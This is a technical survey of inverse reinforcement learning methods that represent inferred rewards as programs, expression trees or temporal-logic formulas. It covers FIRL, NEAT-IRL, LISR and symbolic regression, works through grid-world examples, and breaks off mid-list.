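# Inferring an agent's reward function as a program or symbolic expression

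## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and writing it as a program

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or step, and trains an agent to maximise the total. IRL starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They intended it for teaching a machine a skill by example and for finding out what a natural system is optimising.

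Most IRL methods return a list of weights or a neural network. A smaller line of work looks for the reward among short programs and formulas, which a person can read, edit and run. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), for example, a language model writes candidate rewards in Python. The paper argues that this approach should work partly because a reward is often much simpler to write down than the behaviour that maximises it. An agent may need a complicated policy to get out of a maze, while the reward "reach the exit" takes one line. The argument is strongest for tasks with a goal that somebody can name.

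### A key, a door and a goal

*Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021) uses an eight-by-eight version of Door-Key, a task from the MiniGrid family of grid-world tests, to motivate its method. A wall with one locked door divides the grid. The agent starts on the left, where a key lies on the floor, and the goal tile is on the right.

A *state* is everything about the world that affects what happens next. Here, that includes the agent's cell and heading, the key's location, and whether the door is locked. An *action* is something the agent can do in one step, such as turning, moving forward or dropping the key. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from one run, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it. Many papers use a discount factor to shrink later rewards,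 but the sums below omit it. The *demonstrator* is the person, scripted bot or trained policy that produced the trajectories.

Suppose ten recordings show a demonstrator fetching the key, unlocking the door and walking to the goal. If someone then moves the key to another corner, the objective "unlock the door, reach the goal" still applies, but copying the recorded moves no longer works. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* with the example of a driver crossing a city. A preference for fast roads with few stop signs still applies at an intersection the expert never visited, where a robot that copies turns can fail.

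The classical objective, as Sapora and colleagues write it, is

max over r of min over π of [ J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) ]

where J(π, r) is the expected return of policy π under reward r, and π_E is the demonstrator's policy. In words: find a reward under which the demonstrator does as well as possible against its best rival. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies tie, so the demonstrator counts as optimal under it, and many less silly rewards also fit the same behaviour.

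### One reward in three notations

Let the demonstrator's reward be 10 for reaching the goal, 2 for unlocking the door, −1 for dropping the key while the door is still locked, and −0.1 for any other step, so that dawdling costs something. As a program:

```
def reward(state, event):
    if event == "reach_goal":  return 10
    if event == "unlock_door": return 2
    if event == "drop_key" and state.door_locked: return -1
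    return -0.1
```

The older notation is a weighted sum. A person lists *features*, which are numbers a computer can calculate from each step, and the reward is the sum of each feature times its weight. With the features "reached goal", "unlocked door", "dropped key", "door is locked" and a constant 1, suitable weights reproduce the rules about the goal and the unlocking, but they cannot also reproduce the rule about dropping the key. Dropping the key through an open door leaves the reward at −0.1, so the weight on "dropped key" must be zero. Walking about while the door is locked also leaves it at −0.1, so the weight on "door is locked" must be zero too. The reward for dropping the key while the door is locked is then −0.1, but it should be −1. Adding a sixth feature, "dropped key while door locked", fixes this, but somebody has to think of it. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial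 Imitation Learning*, note that linear rewards often fail to reproduce expert behaviour unless the designer chooses the features very carefully.

When the features are good, though, their weights are easy to read. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) fitted 22 weights to fewer than 2,000 trips from the GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They could express the learned weights in seconds, including a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment on a route. Their predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with routes held back for testing, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

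A neural network takes the raw grid as an array of numbers and passes it through thousands of weights. It can approximate the key-dropping rule without anyone naming it, as well as rules that have no name. Ho and Ermon consider such expressive classes crucial for complex behaviour when there are no hand-crafted features, but they add that this freedom makes IRL easily overfit a finite set of recordings. A network that matches the five lines on every recorded step may still differ from them on an unrecorded one, and it may have no part that corresponds to "while the door is locked".

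The program expresses the combination directly, but someone still has to supply features such as `drop_key` and `door_locked`, or the program has to compute them from the raw grid. Computing them from camera images is very hard, and Sapora and colleagues concede that neural networks suit such inputs better. Programs therefore still need features, but nobody has to list every useful combination of them in advance.

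The constants matter as much as the structure. If the program also returns 2 whenever the agent picks up the key, picking it up and dropping it again yields 2 − 1 = 1 every two steps. An agent with 100 steps can then collect about 50 by repeating this, but less than 14 by finishing the task. Zhou and Li describe this trap. If a demonstrator never repeatedly picks up and drops the key, that is evidence against those constants, so trajectories can determine numbers that a designer would guess badly.

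### Grammar, expression tree and program length

A search has to know what it may write. A *grammar* is the set of rules for this, and a small one is enough for the program above:

```
R ::= number | if C then R else R
C ::= reach_goal | unlock_door | drop_key | door_locked | C and C
```

R stands for a reward, C for a condition that is true or false, and the bars separate the options. Starting from R and replacing each letter by one of its options until no letters remain gives a complete program. The record of those choices is the *expression tree*:

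```
if
├─ reach_goal
├─ 10
└─ if
   ├─ unlock_door
   ├─ 2
   └─ if
      ├─ and
      │  ├─ drop_key
      │  └─ door_locked
      ├─ -1
      └─ -0.1
```

The tree has twelve nodes, so by this count the *program length* is 12. The count depends on the grammar. With arithmetic in place of `if`, and each test read as 1 or 0, the same reward is

10.1 · reach_goal + 2.1 · unlock_door − 0.9 · drop_key · door_locked − 0.1

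which takes fifteen symbols. The product of `drop_key` and `door_locked` does the work of `and`. A preference for short programs is therefore always a preference relative to some language, and a reward that is short in one may be long in another.

The grammar also limits which rewards the search can find. This one has no memory or coordinates, so it can't express a penalty for dropping the key only the second time, or a preference for staying close to the wall. If the demonstrator's reward includes either, the search will return the best incorrect program that the grammar allows. Zhou and Li use a richer grammar, in which the program receives the whole trajectory so far. Their Door-Key reward can make the penalty for dropping the key depend on whether the agent has already unlocked the door. Each such extension enlarges the search space.

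### Two ways to score a candidate

One way to test a candidate reward is to work out how an agent that maximised it would behave, and to compare that with the recordings. This takes a planning or reinforcement learning run for every candidate, the so-called *inner loop*. The comparison also has to tolerate slips, since real demonstrators are rarely perfect. Ziebart and colleagues proposed the formula that much later work adopted:

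P(trajectory | r) = exp(total reward of the trajectory) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(total reward) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal total reward are equally probable, and probability increases exponentially with total reward. This holds when actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, the formula also includes a factor for the probability of each transition.

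Under the five-line reward, a clean run of 12 steps has a return of 10 + 2 − 10 × 0.1 = 11. A successful run of 20 steps has a return of 10.2, which makes it less probable than the clean run by a factor of exp(0.8), about 2.2. A run that wanders for 20 steps and never opens the door has a return of −2, which makes it less probable than the clean run by a factor of exp(13), about 440,000. Recordings of a slow demonstrator therefore lower this candidate's likelihood only a little, while recordings of one that ignores the door almost rule it out. The zero reward makes all trajectories equally probable, so it now scores badly when the recordings cluster on a few routes.

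A candidate's score is the sum of log P over the recordings, and computing Z takes the most work. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them. A backward pass through the states accumulates the exponentiated rewards and gives the probability of each action. A forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each state. If the reward has feature weights, the difference between the demonstrator's feature totals and the model's gives the direction in which to adjust them. Both passes must run again after every change to the reward, and they require a model of how actions change states. Without one, each change requires a full reinforcement learning run instead, which is why Ho and Ermon describe many IRL algorithms as extremely demanding to compute.

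The cheaper route uses a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates whether a given step came from the demonstrator or from some other policy. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build it out of the candidate reward itself:

D(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) / (exp(r(s, a)) + π(a|s))

Here π is the other policy. If it chooses among four actions at random, π(a|s) = 0.25. A step with r = 0 then gets D = 1 / 1.25 = 0.80, meaning it is probably the demonstrator's. A step with r = −3 gets D = 0.05 / 0.30, or about 0.17. D is one half when r = log 0.25, or about −1.39. In the notation of *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), D is the logistic function of r − log π(a|s), so the more often the other policy takes an action, the higher the reward that action needs before it looks like the demonstrator's.

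The score is the average of log D over the demonstrator's steps plus the average of log(1 − D) over the other steps. A candidate that gives 0 to the demonstrator's steps and −3 to the others scores −0.40. Swapping the two values gives a score of −3.40. A candidate that gives −1.39 to every step carries no information and scores −1.39. Computing the score requires running the candidate over stored steps, but no planning.

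This saving can make the true reward score worse than a constant. When the five-line reward is the candidate and the random policy is the comparison, nearly every step from either the demonstrator or the random policy has r = −0.1 and hence D = 0.78. That value is wrong for those from the random policy, and the total comes to about −1.7, lower than a constant reward's. Fu and colleagues explain that with a step-by-step discriminator, the best-scoring r is the log-probability of the demonstrator's own action. This r scores every move, whereas the demonstrator's actual reward may give credit only at milestones. Their full method adds a separate term to account for the difference. Sapora and colleagues, who use the discriminator score to rank Python rewards, avoid the problem in one set of mazes by counting only the last state of each demonstrator trajectory as a positive example.

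The choice of contrast set also affects which reward scores best. A random agent seldom holds the key for long, so a reward for holding the key separates its trajectories from the demonstrations quite well, but an agent trained on that reward would stand still holding the key. The usual remedy is to train an agent on the current best reward, add its trajectories to the contrast set and rescore the candidates. This requires reinforcement learning again, but once per round instead of once per candidate.

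Two neural methods of this family are the usual baselines for reward programs. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from Ho and Ermon, trains a policy against a neural discriminator until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy's steps from the demonstrator's. This produces a policy but no reward, since the finished discriminator gives 0.5 for every step, and according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), GAIL does not fully qualify as IRL. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from Fu and colleagues, also trains a policy against a discriminator, but gives the discriminator the form shown above, with a neural network for r. A researcher can then extract r and train a new agent on it, even in an environment with different dynamics.

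### Why fitting a program takes a search

Neural rewards are comparatively easy to fit because a small change to one weight changes the score slightly, so calculus can give the direction of improvement for all the weights at once. The four constants in the five-line program can be fitted the same way, since changing −1 to −1.1 shifts the score smoothly. Gradient descent can't be used on the program's structure, because there is nothing halfway between `drop_key` and `unlock_door`, or between an `if` and a bare number.

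Even the constants in a program can be hard to infer. Zhou and Li start from a *sketch*, a partly written program whose unknown numbers are called *holes*. One line of their Door-Key sketch multiplies the number of times the agent has closed the door by one hole, adds another hole, and tests whether the result is below zero. A small change to either hole usually doesn't affect the outcome of the test, but past some value the outcome flips. Zhou and Li therefore sample complete programs and gradually concentrate the sampling on those that score well.

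Sapora and colleagues likewise cite the loss of gradients as their reason for using *evolutionary search*, which keeps a population of candidates, varies them, and retains those with the highest *fitness*, the score used to rank them. In expression trees, *mutation* replaces a random subtree with another, and *crossover* swaps subtrees between two parent trees. In the tree above, a mutation might replace the `and` subtree with `door_locked` alone. Almost every step before the door opens would then carry a penalty of 1, so the reward would encourage the agent to hurry instead of looking after the key. Because small edits can change a reward completely, each new tree must be scored separately.

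### Inferring, designing and discovering a reward

Reward code also appears in two neighbouring lines of work whose results are easy to mistake for IRL. *Inferring* a reward means working out from trajectories which reward the demonstrator actually maximises. *Designing* a reward requires no demonstrator. It starts from a description of the task, such as "open the door and reach the goal", and succeeds if an agent trained on the reward does what the writer of the description wanted. Sapora and colleagues make this distinction between their own work and Code as Reward, a system by Venuto and colleagues that depends on task descriptions or goal states.

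*Discovering* a reward means finding a new reward that helps an agent raise a score the researcher can already measure. *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) evolves symbolic trees that turn observations into a single number, and agents learn their policies from that number instead of a dense reward from the environment. Eureka, a 2023 system by Ma and colleagues, combines designing with discovering. A language model writes the reward code, and the system uses the true reward signal to judge which version is better. Sapora and colleagues do not use that signal.

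Reward inference, design and discovery all produce reward programs, and they can share a grammar and a search procedure. But a good result in design or discovery is weak evidence that inference would have worked, because the researcher there can check each candidate against the true score, which someone with only trajectories cannot do. A discovered reward may even be useful because it differs from what anyone wants. In the grid world, for example, a bonus for touching doors could speed up learning even though no demonstrator cares about doors.

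## Constructed features and evolved expressions, 2010 to 2020

Most IRL methods before 2010 wrote the reward as a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, so whoever chose the features had to know roughly what the demonstrator cared about before the inference began. A researcher can avoid features by giving every state its own reward and picking the values that make the demonstrations most probable. But as Levine, Popović and Koltun explain in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, such a reward is unlikely to have meaningful structure and can't be transferred to a new environment. For example, a table of rewards for the 64 cells of an eight-by-eight grid has no values for the cells in a ninth column.

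From 2010 to 2020, several groups used search to build reward expressions. Some inferred rewards from demonstrations and some produced expressions a person can read, but few did both.

### Features built from smaller features

The same three researchers had proposed one answer a year before their Gaussian-process paper, in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010). Their method, FIRL, still needs input from a person, but only a large collection of *component features*. These are simple tests such as "in the right lane" or "driving at speed 3", and most of them may be irrelevant. FIRL joins components with "and" to make the features that the reward uses. Levine and colleagues alternate between two steps:

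1. Choose a reward value for every state. The demonstrations act as constraints: in each recorded state, the recorded action must be the best one available. Among all the values that satisfy this, a quadratic program (a minimisation of squared distances under constraints) picks those closest to a reward that the current features can express.
2. Fit a *regression tree* to these values. The tree sorts states by yes-or-no questions about the component features and predicts the average value in each leaf. The path to a leaf is a conjunction of answers, and the leaves become the new features for step 1.

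The key-and-door grid shows what the second step adds. Suppose the state records whether the agent has just dropped the key, and step 1 has given −1 to dropping the key while the door is locked and −0.1 to the other three combinations of the two tests. A tree with a single leaf predicts the average, −0.325, and has a total squared error of 0.61. Splitting on `drop_key` lowers the error to about 0.41, and splitting the "yes" branch again on `door_locked` lowers it to zero. This second split creates a leaf for the feature "dropped key while door locked", which a person had to think of when the reward was a plain weighted sum. Splitting on something irrelevant, such as the colour of the wall, would not lower the error, so the tree would not include that split.

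FIRL's output is readable because a regression tree is a set of nested `if` statements with a number at the end of each branch. It is much like the programs that the small grammar for the key-and-door reward can generate. FIRL returns the constructed features along with the reward, and both can be reused in a new environment where the component features still have a meaning.

They tested this on a simulated highway with two expert drivers. The "lawful" expert drives fast except in the right lane, and the "outlaw" drives fast but slows down near police cars. Each rule depends on a combination of speed with either lane or police, so a weighted sum of the component features can't express it. The table compares FIRL with three methods. Maximum margin planning (MMP) and the method of Abbeel and Ng both fit weights to all the component features. MMPBoost starts from MMP's weights and adds new features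 by training small decision trees to distinguish the expert's path from the best path under the current reward.

| Policy | Lawful: wrong actions | Lawful: feature distance | Lawful: average speed | Outlaw: wrong actions | Outlaw: feature distance | Outlaw: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
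| MMPBoost, given a speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

"Wrong actions" is the share of choices that differ from the expert's, and "feature distance" measures how far a policy's average feature values lie from the expert's. FIRL is only four points better than MMP on wrong actions for the lawful driver. But the MMP car covers a short distance, slows to speed 1 and stays there, while the FIRL car drives at nearly the expert's pace. The share of wrong actions is therefore a poor guide to whether a method has found the reward. Average speed can also mislead. Levine and colleagues started one version of MMPBoost with a speed feature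 known to be relevant, and it matches the lawful expert's average speed to three decimals but sometimes speeds in the right lane.

They attribute the gap to MMPBoost training its classifiers on only two paths, the expert's and the current best, while step 1 of FIRL uses every state and so accounts for a new feature's effects elsewhere. MMPBoost also has no way to discard irrelevant features. The comparison comes from the FIRL paper itself and covers one environment, with experts whose rules are well suited to conjunctions.

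FIRL also assumes a perfect demonstrator. Step 1 treats each recorded action as optimal, so a mistake becomes a constraint that the reward has to satisfy. In their later paper, Levine and colleagues ran FIRL on *objectworld*, a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects, where each move has a 30% chance of going in a different random direction. The true reward is positive in cells that are both within three cells of one colour and within two cells of another, negative near the first colour alone, and zero elsewhere. FIRL's component features tested whether the nearest object of a given colour was closer than some number of cells, so combining two of them could describe the positive region, but the demonstrations came from a policy that makes mistakes.

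FIRL consistently did worse than the paper's new method, which models the reward as a smooth function of the features (a Gaussian process) and allows for errors by the demonstrator. With 16 or more example paths, the new method's rewards performed as well as the true one. The researchers think imperfect demonstrations were the likely cause of FIRL's shortfall. If so, a grammar that can express the true reward does not help much when the scoring rule does not allow for errors. The Gaussian process is less readable. It gives each feature a relevance weight that a person can inspect, but the reward itself is computed by interpolating between stored points.

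Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept FIRL's conjunctions but replaced its hard constraints with probabilities. Their algorithm tries many sets of conjunctions and weights, favouring those that make the demonstrations likely. A user can keep the single most probable reward or average over all of them. Budhraja and Oates (2016) report in *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the average reproduces the demonstrator's actions significantly better. The average is also harder to read, because it combines many different lists of features.

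### Programs evolved for a task score

Genetic programming, which is evolutionary search over programs, can search for distances, ratios and thresholds that depend on another variable, none of which a conjunction can express. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) applied it to rewards with PushGP, a system that evolves programs in a language that can express any computable function.

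His test was Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. Drinking removes its thirst for one step, after which thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Eating removes hunger for one step, and the agent's score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. The obvious reward function rewards only those steps, but an agent that gets no reward for drinking is slow to learn that it must drink before it can eat. Adding a small reward for not being thirsty could help it learn faster.

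Each candidate program read some of the state variables and returned a number. An agent learned with that number as its reward, and the agent's score across a range of food and water positions became the program's fitness. Niekum compared the results with the best reward from an earlier brute-force search by Singh, Lewis and Barto, who had tried a coarse list of values for combinations of hunger and thirst. PushGP found a better reward with the same two variables, because it could use values between the listed ones, and a slightly better one when it was also given the agent's coordinates.

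He then added two or four *distractor* variables, random integers with no bearing on the task. They slowed the search relatively little. In the highway task, FIRL could similarly ignore irrelevant inputs, but it learned which inputs mattered from a demonstrator rather than from the score, as PushGP did.

In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) identify three kinds of problem where searching for a reward function this way may help: a range of environments, an environment that changes over time, and an agent with a short life. W. Langdon, who maintains a bibliography of genetic programming, adds in his entry for the paper that the gain looks slight when the environment stays fixed and larger when it changes or the agent's life is short. This fits the idea that an evolved reward mainly saves learning time, which matters less when the agent has a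 long time to learn.

Niekum's search is reward discovery, not IRL, because the fitness is a task score and there is no demonstrator. The evolved rewards are programs, so in principle they are readable, but the paper plots their scores without printing any of the programs.

### Evolved networks scored against a demonstrator

To infer a reward by evolution, a researcher has to score candidates by their agreement with the demonstrator instead of by task performance. Budhraja and Oates did this in NEAT-IRL, which uses NEAT, an algorithm that evolves both the structure and the weights of neural networks. NEAT starts with inputs connected directly to the output, and mutation adds neurons and connections.

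In NEAT-IRL, each network takes the features of a grid cell as input and returns a number. These numbers determine which way an agent would move from every cell, and the fitness is calculated by comparing those moves with the recorded ones. A move in the demonstrator's direction counts 1, a move in the opposite direction −1, and anything else 0. If the demonstrator went right, right, up, up and the agent goes right, right, right, down, the fitness is 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1. The search stops early if a network reproduces every recorded move.

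That stopping rule tests the network on only a small part of the grid. In the main experiments, the algorithm saw eight recordings of four steps each, which cover at most 32 of the grid's 256 cells. A network can earn the maximum fitness regardless of where it sends the agent from the other cells. Budhraja and Oates acknowledge that stopping early may leave the network underfitted.

It is also unclear whether the output is really a reward. The paper's overview diagram labels it a reward, but the text describes it as a *state value*, the total reward an agent can expect from a given cell onwards. In a corridor of four cells with a reward of 10 in the last, where the run ends, and a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 10 and the values are 7.29, 8.1, 9, 10. Scoring with values takes less computation, because the agent can step to the neighbouring cell with the highest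 value without running a planner. Subtracting the discounted value of the next cell recovers the reward, as in 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. But a value depends on the walls and distances of one grid, and the researchers concede that values transfer poorly to other environments. This defeats much of the purpose of IRL for someone who wants to know what the demonstrator is trying to achieve.

The researchers compared NEAT-IRL with the Gaussian-process method and with Choi and Kim's averaged rewards. On a variant of the grid problem with simpler mathematics, where 30% of moves went astray, NEAT-IRL predicted the demonstrator's actions better than the Gaussian process but worse than Choi and Kim's method. On ordinary grids where every move succeeded, the Gaussian process performed best. NEAT-IRL was the slowest method in all four settings.

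Budhraja and Oates did better with a hybrid that fed the rewards from successive iterations of Choi and Kim's algorithm into an evolved network instead of simply averaging them. On four-by-four grids with one goal, the network mispredicted 25.5% of actions, compared with 23.1% for the average. With four goals, the network mispredicted 46.7% and the average 49.5%. So the network's extra flexibility helped when the reward had several peaks.

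NEAT-IRL infers a reward function from a demonstrator, but represents it as a neural network. The network may be smaller than a hand-designed one, but a person still can't read the reward function from its connection weights. Replacing the network with an expression tree would keep the fitness function based on the demonstrator and produce a formula.

### LISR

Expression trees returned in 2020, though without a demonstrator to learn from. In *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Hassam Sheikh, Shauharda Khadka and colleagues present LISR, a method that evolves trees to serve as rewards for deep reinforcement learning. They built the trees from arithmetic and logical operators and capped them at three layers to keep them small.

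LISR maintains two populations. One consists of neural policies that improve by evolution alone: the best survive, and the algorithm mixes and perturbs their weights to make new ones. The other consists of *symbolic learners*. A symbolic learner is a neural policy paired with a reward tree, and it improves by gradient descent on the reward that its tree computes. One generation proceeds as follows:

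1. Every policy from both populations acts in the environment. All of their steps go into a shared *replay buffer*, a store of past experience.
2. Each symbolic learner draws steps from the buffer, calculates their rewards with its own tree, and updates its policy.
3. The algorithm ranks the policies by *episode score*, the sum of everything the environment paid during the run. The best evolved policies and the best trees survive and breed, the trees by mutation and crossover of their subtrees.
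4. The policy with the highest score, from whichever population, becomes the champion.

The buffer makes this practical. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a stored step includes the reward the environment gave. Here each tree assigns its own reward when its learner draws the step, so one recorded movement of a robot leg can train many learners on different rewards. The symbolic learners also benefit from what the evolved policies discover. No learner receives the environment's step-by-step reward, which LISR gets only as a total at the end of each episode.

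The baselines were evolved policies alone, symbolic learners alone, and Curiosity, a neural method that adds an exploration bonus to the environment's dense rewards. Training used tens of millions of frames or more per task.

On MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies, the tasks were to control HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Swimmer. LISR clearly beat evolution alone on the first three. On Swimmer, both found the best solution quickly, though evolution was slightly faster. Symbolic learners alone performed badly on these tasks, but did slightly better than Curiosity on three of the four.

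The discrete tasks were LunarLander and Amidar, which the researchers group as Atari games, and PixelCopter and Catcher, two simpler games from Pygame. LISR performed best on all of them except Catcher, where Curiosity matched it. Sheikh and colleagues write that symbolic learners alone achieved the maximum score on PixelCopter and Catcher, but in the plot caption they name the Atari tasks instead. The caption looks like a mistake, since such small trees are more likely to suffice on the low-dimensional Pygame tasks.

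The hardest tests were in Google Research Football, a simulated football game. When the goal was empty, LISR, plain evolution and IMPALA, an established algorithm that learns from dense rewards, all found good policies within five million steps. When three attackers faced a defender and a goalkeeper, IMPALA did better than LISR, though the researchers still call LISR's strategies competitive. They did not test symbolic learners alone there.

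LISR's champion may be one of the evolved policies, which never used a symbolic reward, so a high LISR score does not by itself show that any of the reward trees was good. Sheikh and colleagues argue that LISR differs from plain evolution chiefly in its symbolic learners, so its margin on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper must come from them. This is reasonable, but the symbolic learners also add gradient descent and the reuse of stored experience, which could also contribute to the margin. The baselines do not include a run with random, unevolved trees, which would have separated these contributions.

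Curiosity's failure on MuJoCo is also weak evidence. Curiosity learned nothing useful there, even with dense rewards and an algorithm that the researchers describe as state of the art on several benchmarks. This suggests that the exploration bonus was poorly matched to the algorithm, more than it suggests a strength of symbolic trees.

The runs with symbolic learners alone are therefore the cleaner test. They are evidence that evolution can find a three-layer tree that is a sufficient reward for a simple game with a handful of meaningful observations. The same search did not find a sufficient reward for controlling a many-jointed body.

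LISR also discovers rewards rather than inferring them, because its ranking step needs the environment's own score. The researchers print one tree evolved for PixelCopter and claim only that it is easier to analyse than a network with thousands of parameters, not that it is interpretable.

Sheikh and colleagues claim novelty in two ways. The narrower claim is that, to their knowledge, nobody had used symbolic regression to estimate rewards for *deep* reinforcement learning, and the work from 2010 does not contradict it. The broader claim drops the word "deep" and denies any earlier use on the reward function of a reinforcement learning algorithm. This does not hold up, because Niekum, Barto and Spector had evolved reward programs by genetic programming ten years before. The distinction between symbolic regression and genetic programming does not support the broader claim, since LISR itself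 searches by applying mutation and crossover to a population of trees, and Langdon describes the 2010 search, which used only floating-point numbers, as much like ordinary tree-based genetic programming.

### Fitting a formula to a learned reward

A researcher who has only recordings of an agent's behavior can still obtain a reward formula in two stages. The researcher first infers a neural reward with an ordinary IRL method such as adversarial IRL, then runs the network on many states and uses symbolic regression to fit a formula to the rewards it returns. The second stage takes little compute because scoring a formula only requires comparing numbers, without training an agent.

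Suppose a demonstrator moves along a corridor with positions 0 to 4, and a neural reward function trained on its trajectories gives those positions rewards of −3.1, −2.0, −0.9, −0.1 and −1.0. The best-fitting straight line has a total squared error of 1.63, compared with 0.03 for the formula −|x − 3|, which penalises distance from position 3. The table also includes two polynomials, and counts each formula's symbols as nodes in an expression tree.

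| Formula | Symbols | Squared error | Best position from 0 to 4 | Reward at position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61x − 2.64 | 5 | 1.63 | 4 | 0.4 |
| −abs(x − 3) | 5 | 0.03 | 3 | −2.0 |
| x(1.839 − 0.307x) − 3.254 | 9 | 0.31 | 3 | −1.7 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 17 | 0 | 3 | −6.1 |

The line and the absolute value are equally short, so the choice between them depends on their error. They also lead to different behaviour, since an agent that maximises the line walks past position 3 to the end of the corridor. The fourth-degree polynomial reproduces all five numbers, including the stray tenths that are probably noise, but predicts an implausible penalty one cell further on. If the grammar lacked an absolute value, the search would return something like the quadratic, which leads the agent to the right position but has the wrong shape. A regression tree of the kind FIRL fits would need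 a separate leaf for each of the five positions and could not predict a sensible reward for a sixth.

The weakness of this route is that the formula describes the network, which may a be poor model of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator always started at position 2 or beyond, the recordings contain nothing about positions 0 and 1. The network still returns numbers there, and the regression fits them along with the rest. The network may also have learned more than the goal. A discriminator that evaluates single steps can push the reward towards the log-probability of the demonstrator's actions, and a formula fitted to that reward would describe habits. Niekum mentions another source of ambiguity, the *shaping* terms that Ng, Harada and Russell studied in 1999, which alter a reward without changing the best policy. Two training runs could yield networks that differ by such a term, and symbolic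 regression would then return different formulas for the same demonstrator.

Squared error can also rank formulas in the wrong order. Lowering −|x − 3| by 0.5 everywhere raises its error to 1.18 but doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that spends a fixed number of steps in the corridor. A formula that matches the network perfectly at positions 0 to 3 and returns 0 at position 4 has an error of only 1.00, but it sends the agent to the wrong cell. To catch this, one can train or plan with the best few formulas and compare the resulting behaviour with the recordings, which brings back the inner loop for those formulas.

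Sheikh and colleagues cite related work that applies symbolic regression to value functions and to policies. A formula for a value function depends on the layout of one environment, a drawback it shares with NEAT-IRL, and a formula for a policy describes the actions but leaves the reader to infer the goal. FIRL is closer to the two-stage method than either, since it also solves for a table of rewards and then fits an expression, in this case a tree, to it. But after every fit, FIRL returns to the demonstrations and solves for the rewards again, so the next round corrects a tree that fits the table but contradicts the demonstrator.

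## Logical formulas and regular expressions as candidate rewards, from 2018

FIRL, LISR and the other searches from 2010 to 2020 produced rewards that score one state or one step at a time. Such a reward can't express "first the key, then the door" unless the state records a visit to the key. Suppose a demonstrator always touches a key tile before a door tile, nothing is locked, and the state records only the agent's cell. A trajectory that visits the key and then the door has the same return as one that visits the same cells in reverse order, because the rewards along both have the same sum.

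Discounting breaks the tie because later rewards count for less, but the preferred order then depends on distances in the grid. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) give an example of this fragility in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. They used maximum entropy IRL to fit a reward to recordings of a robot that must reach a recharging tile without touching lava. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent that maximised this reward did the task correctly. When they removed one recharging tile and kept the reward and discount factor the same, the agent went into the lava.

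A designer can also add a flag to the state, such as "has touched the key", but only if they know in advance which flag matters. Recording the whole history instead is impractical because, with five tile colours, there are almost ten million possible ten-step colour sequences.

A formula over the whole trajectory can express the order directly. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write such formulas in *temporal logic*, which adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". They use three that look backwards:

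- H a ("historically a") means that a has held at every step so far.
- P a ("once a") means that a has held at least once.
- a S b ("a since b") means that a has held at every step since b last held.

The rule about the key and the door is then H(door → P key) ∧ P door. It requires the agent to visit the key tile before the door tile, and to reach the door tile at some point. The sequence key, floor, door satisfies the formula. The sequence door, key violates the first half, and visiting only the key violates the second. A trajectory gets a reward of 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The researchers call such a formula a *specification*.

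Ordinary reinforcement learning still works with these rewards. *DeepDFA* (2026) explains that an automaton can track progress through the task, with states such as "no key yet", "key touched" and "rule broken". If the agent observes the automaton's state as well as its own cell, the reward again depends only on what the agent currently observes. A reward machine is such an automaton that outputs numerical rewards, and later work infers those numbers from demonstrations.

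### Comparing the demonstrator with a random agent

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues favour a formula if the demonstrator satisfies it far more often than an agent choosing actions at random. They start from the maximum entropy formula of Ziebart and colleagues, but a trajectory's total reward is now some constant λ if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. With only two possible rewards, the sum Z no longer requires planning. It follows from two rates:

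- φ̄ is the demonstrator's rate of satisfying formula φ, estimated from the recordings.
- φ̃ is the random agent's rate.

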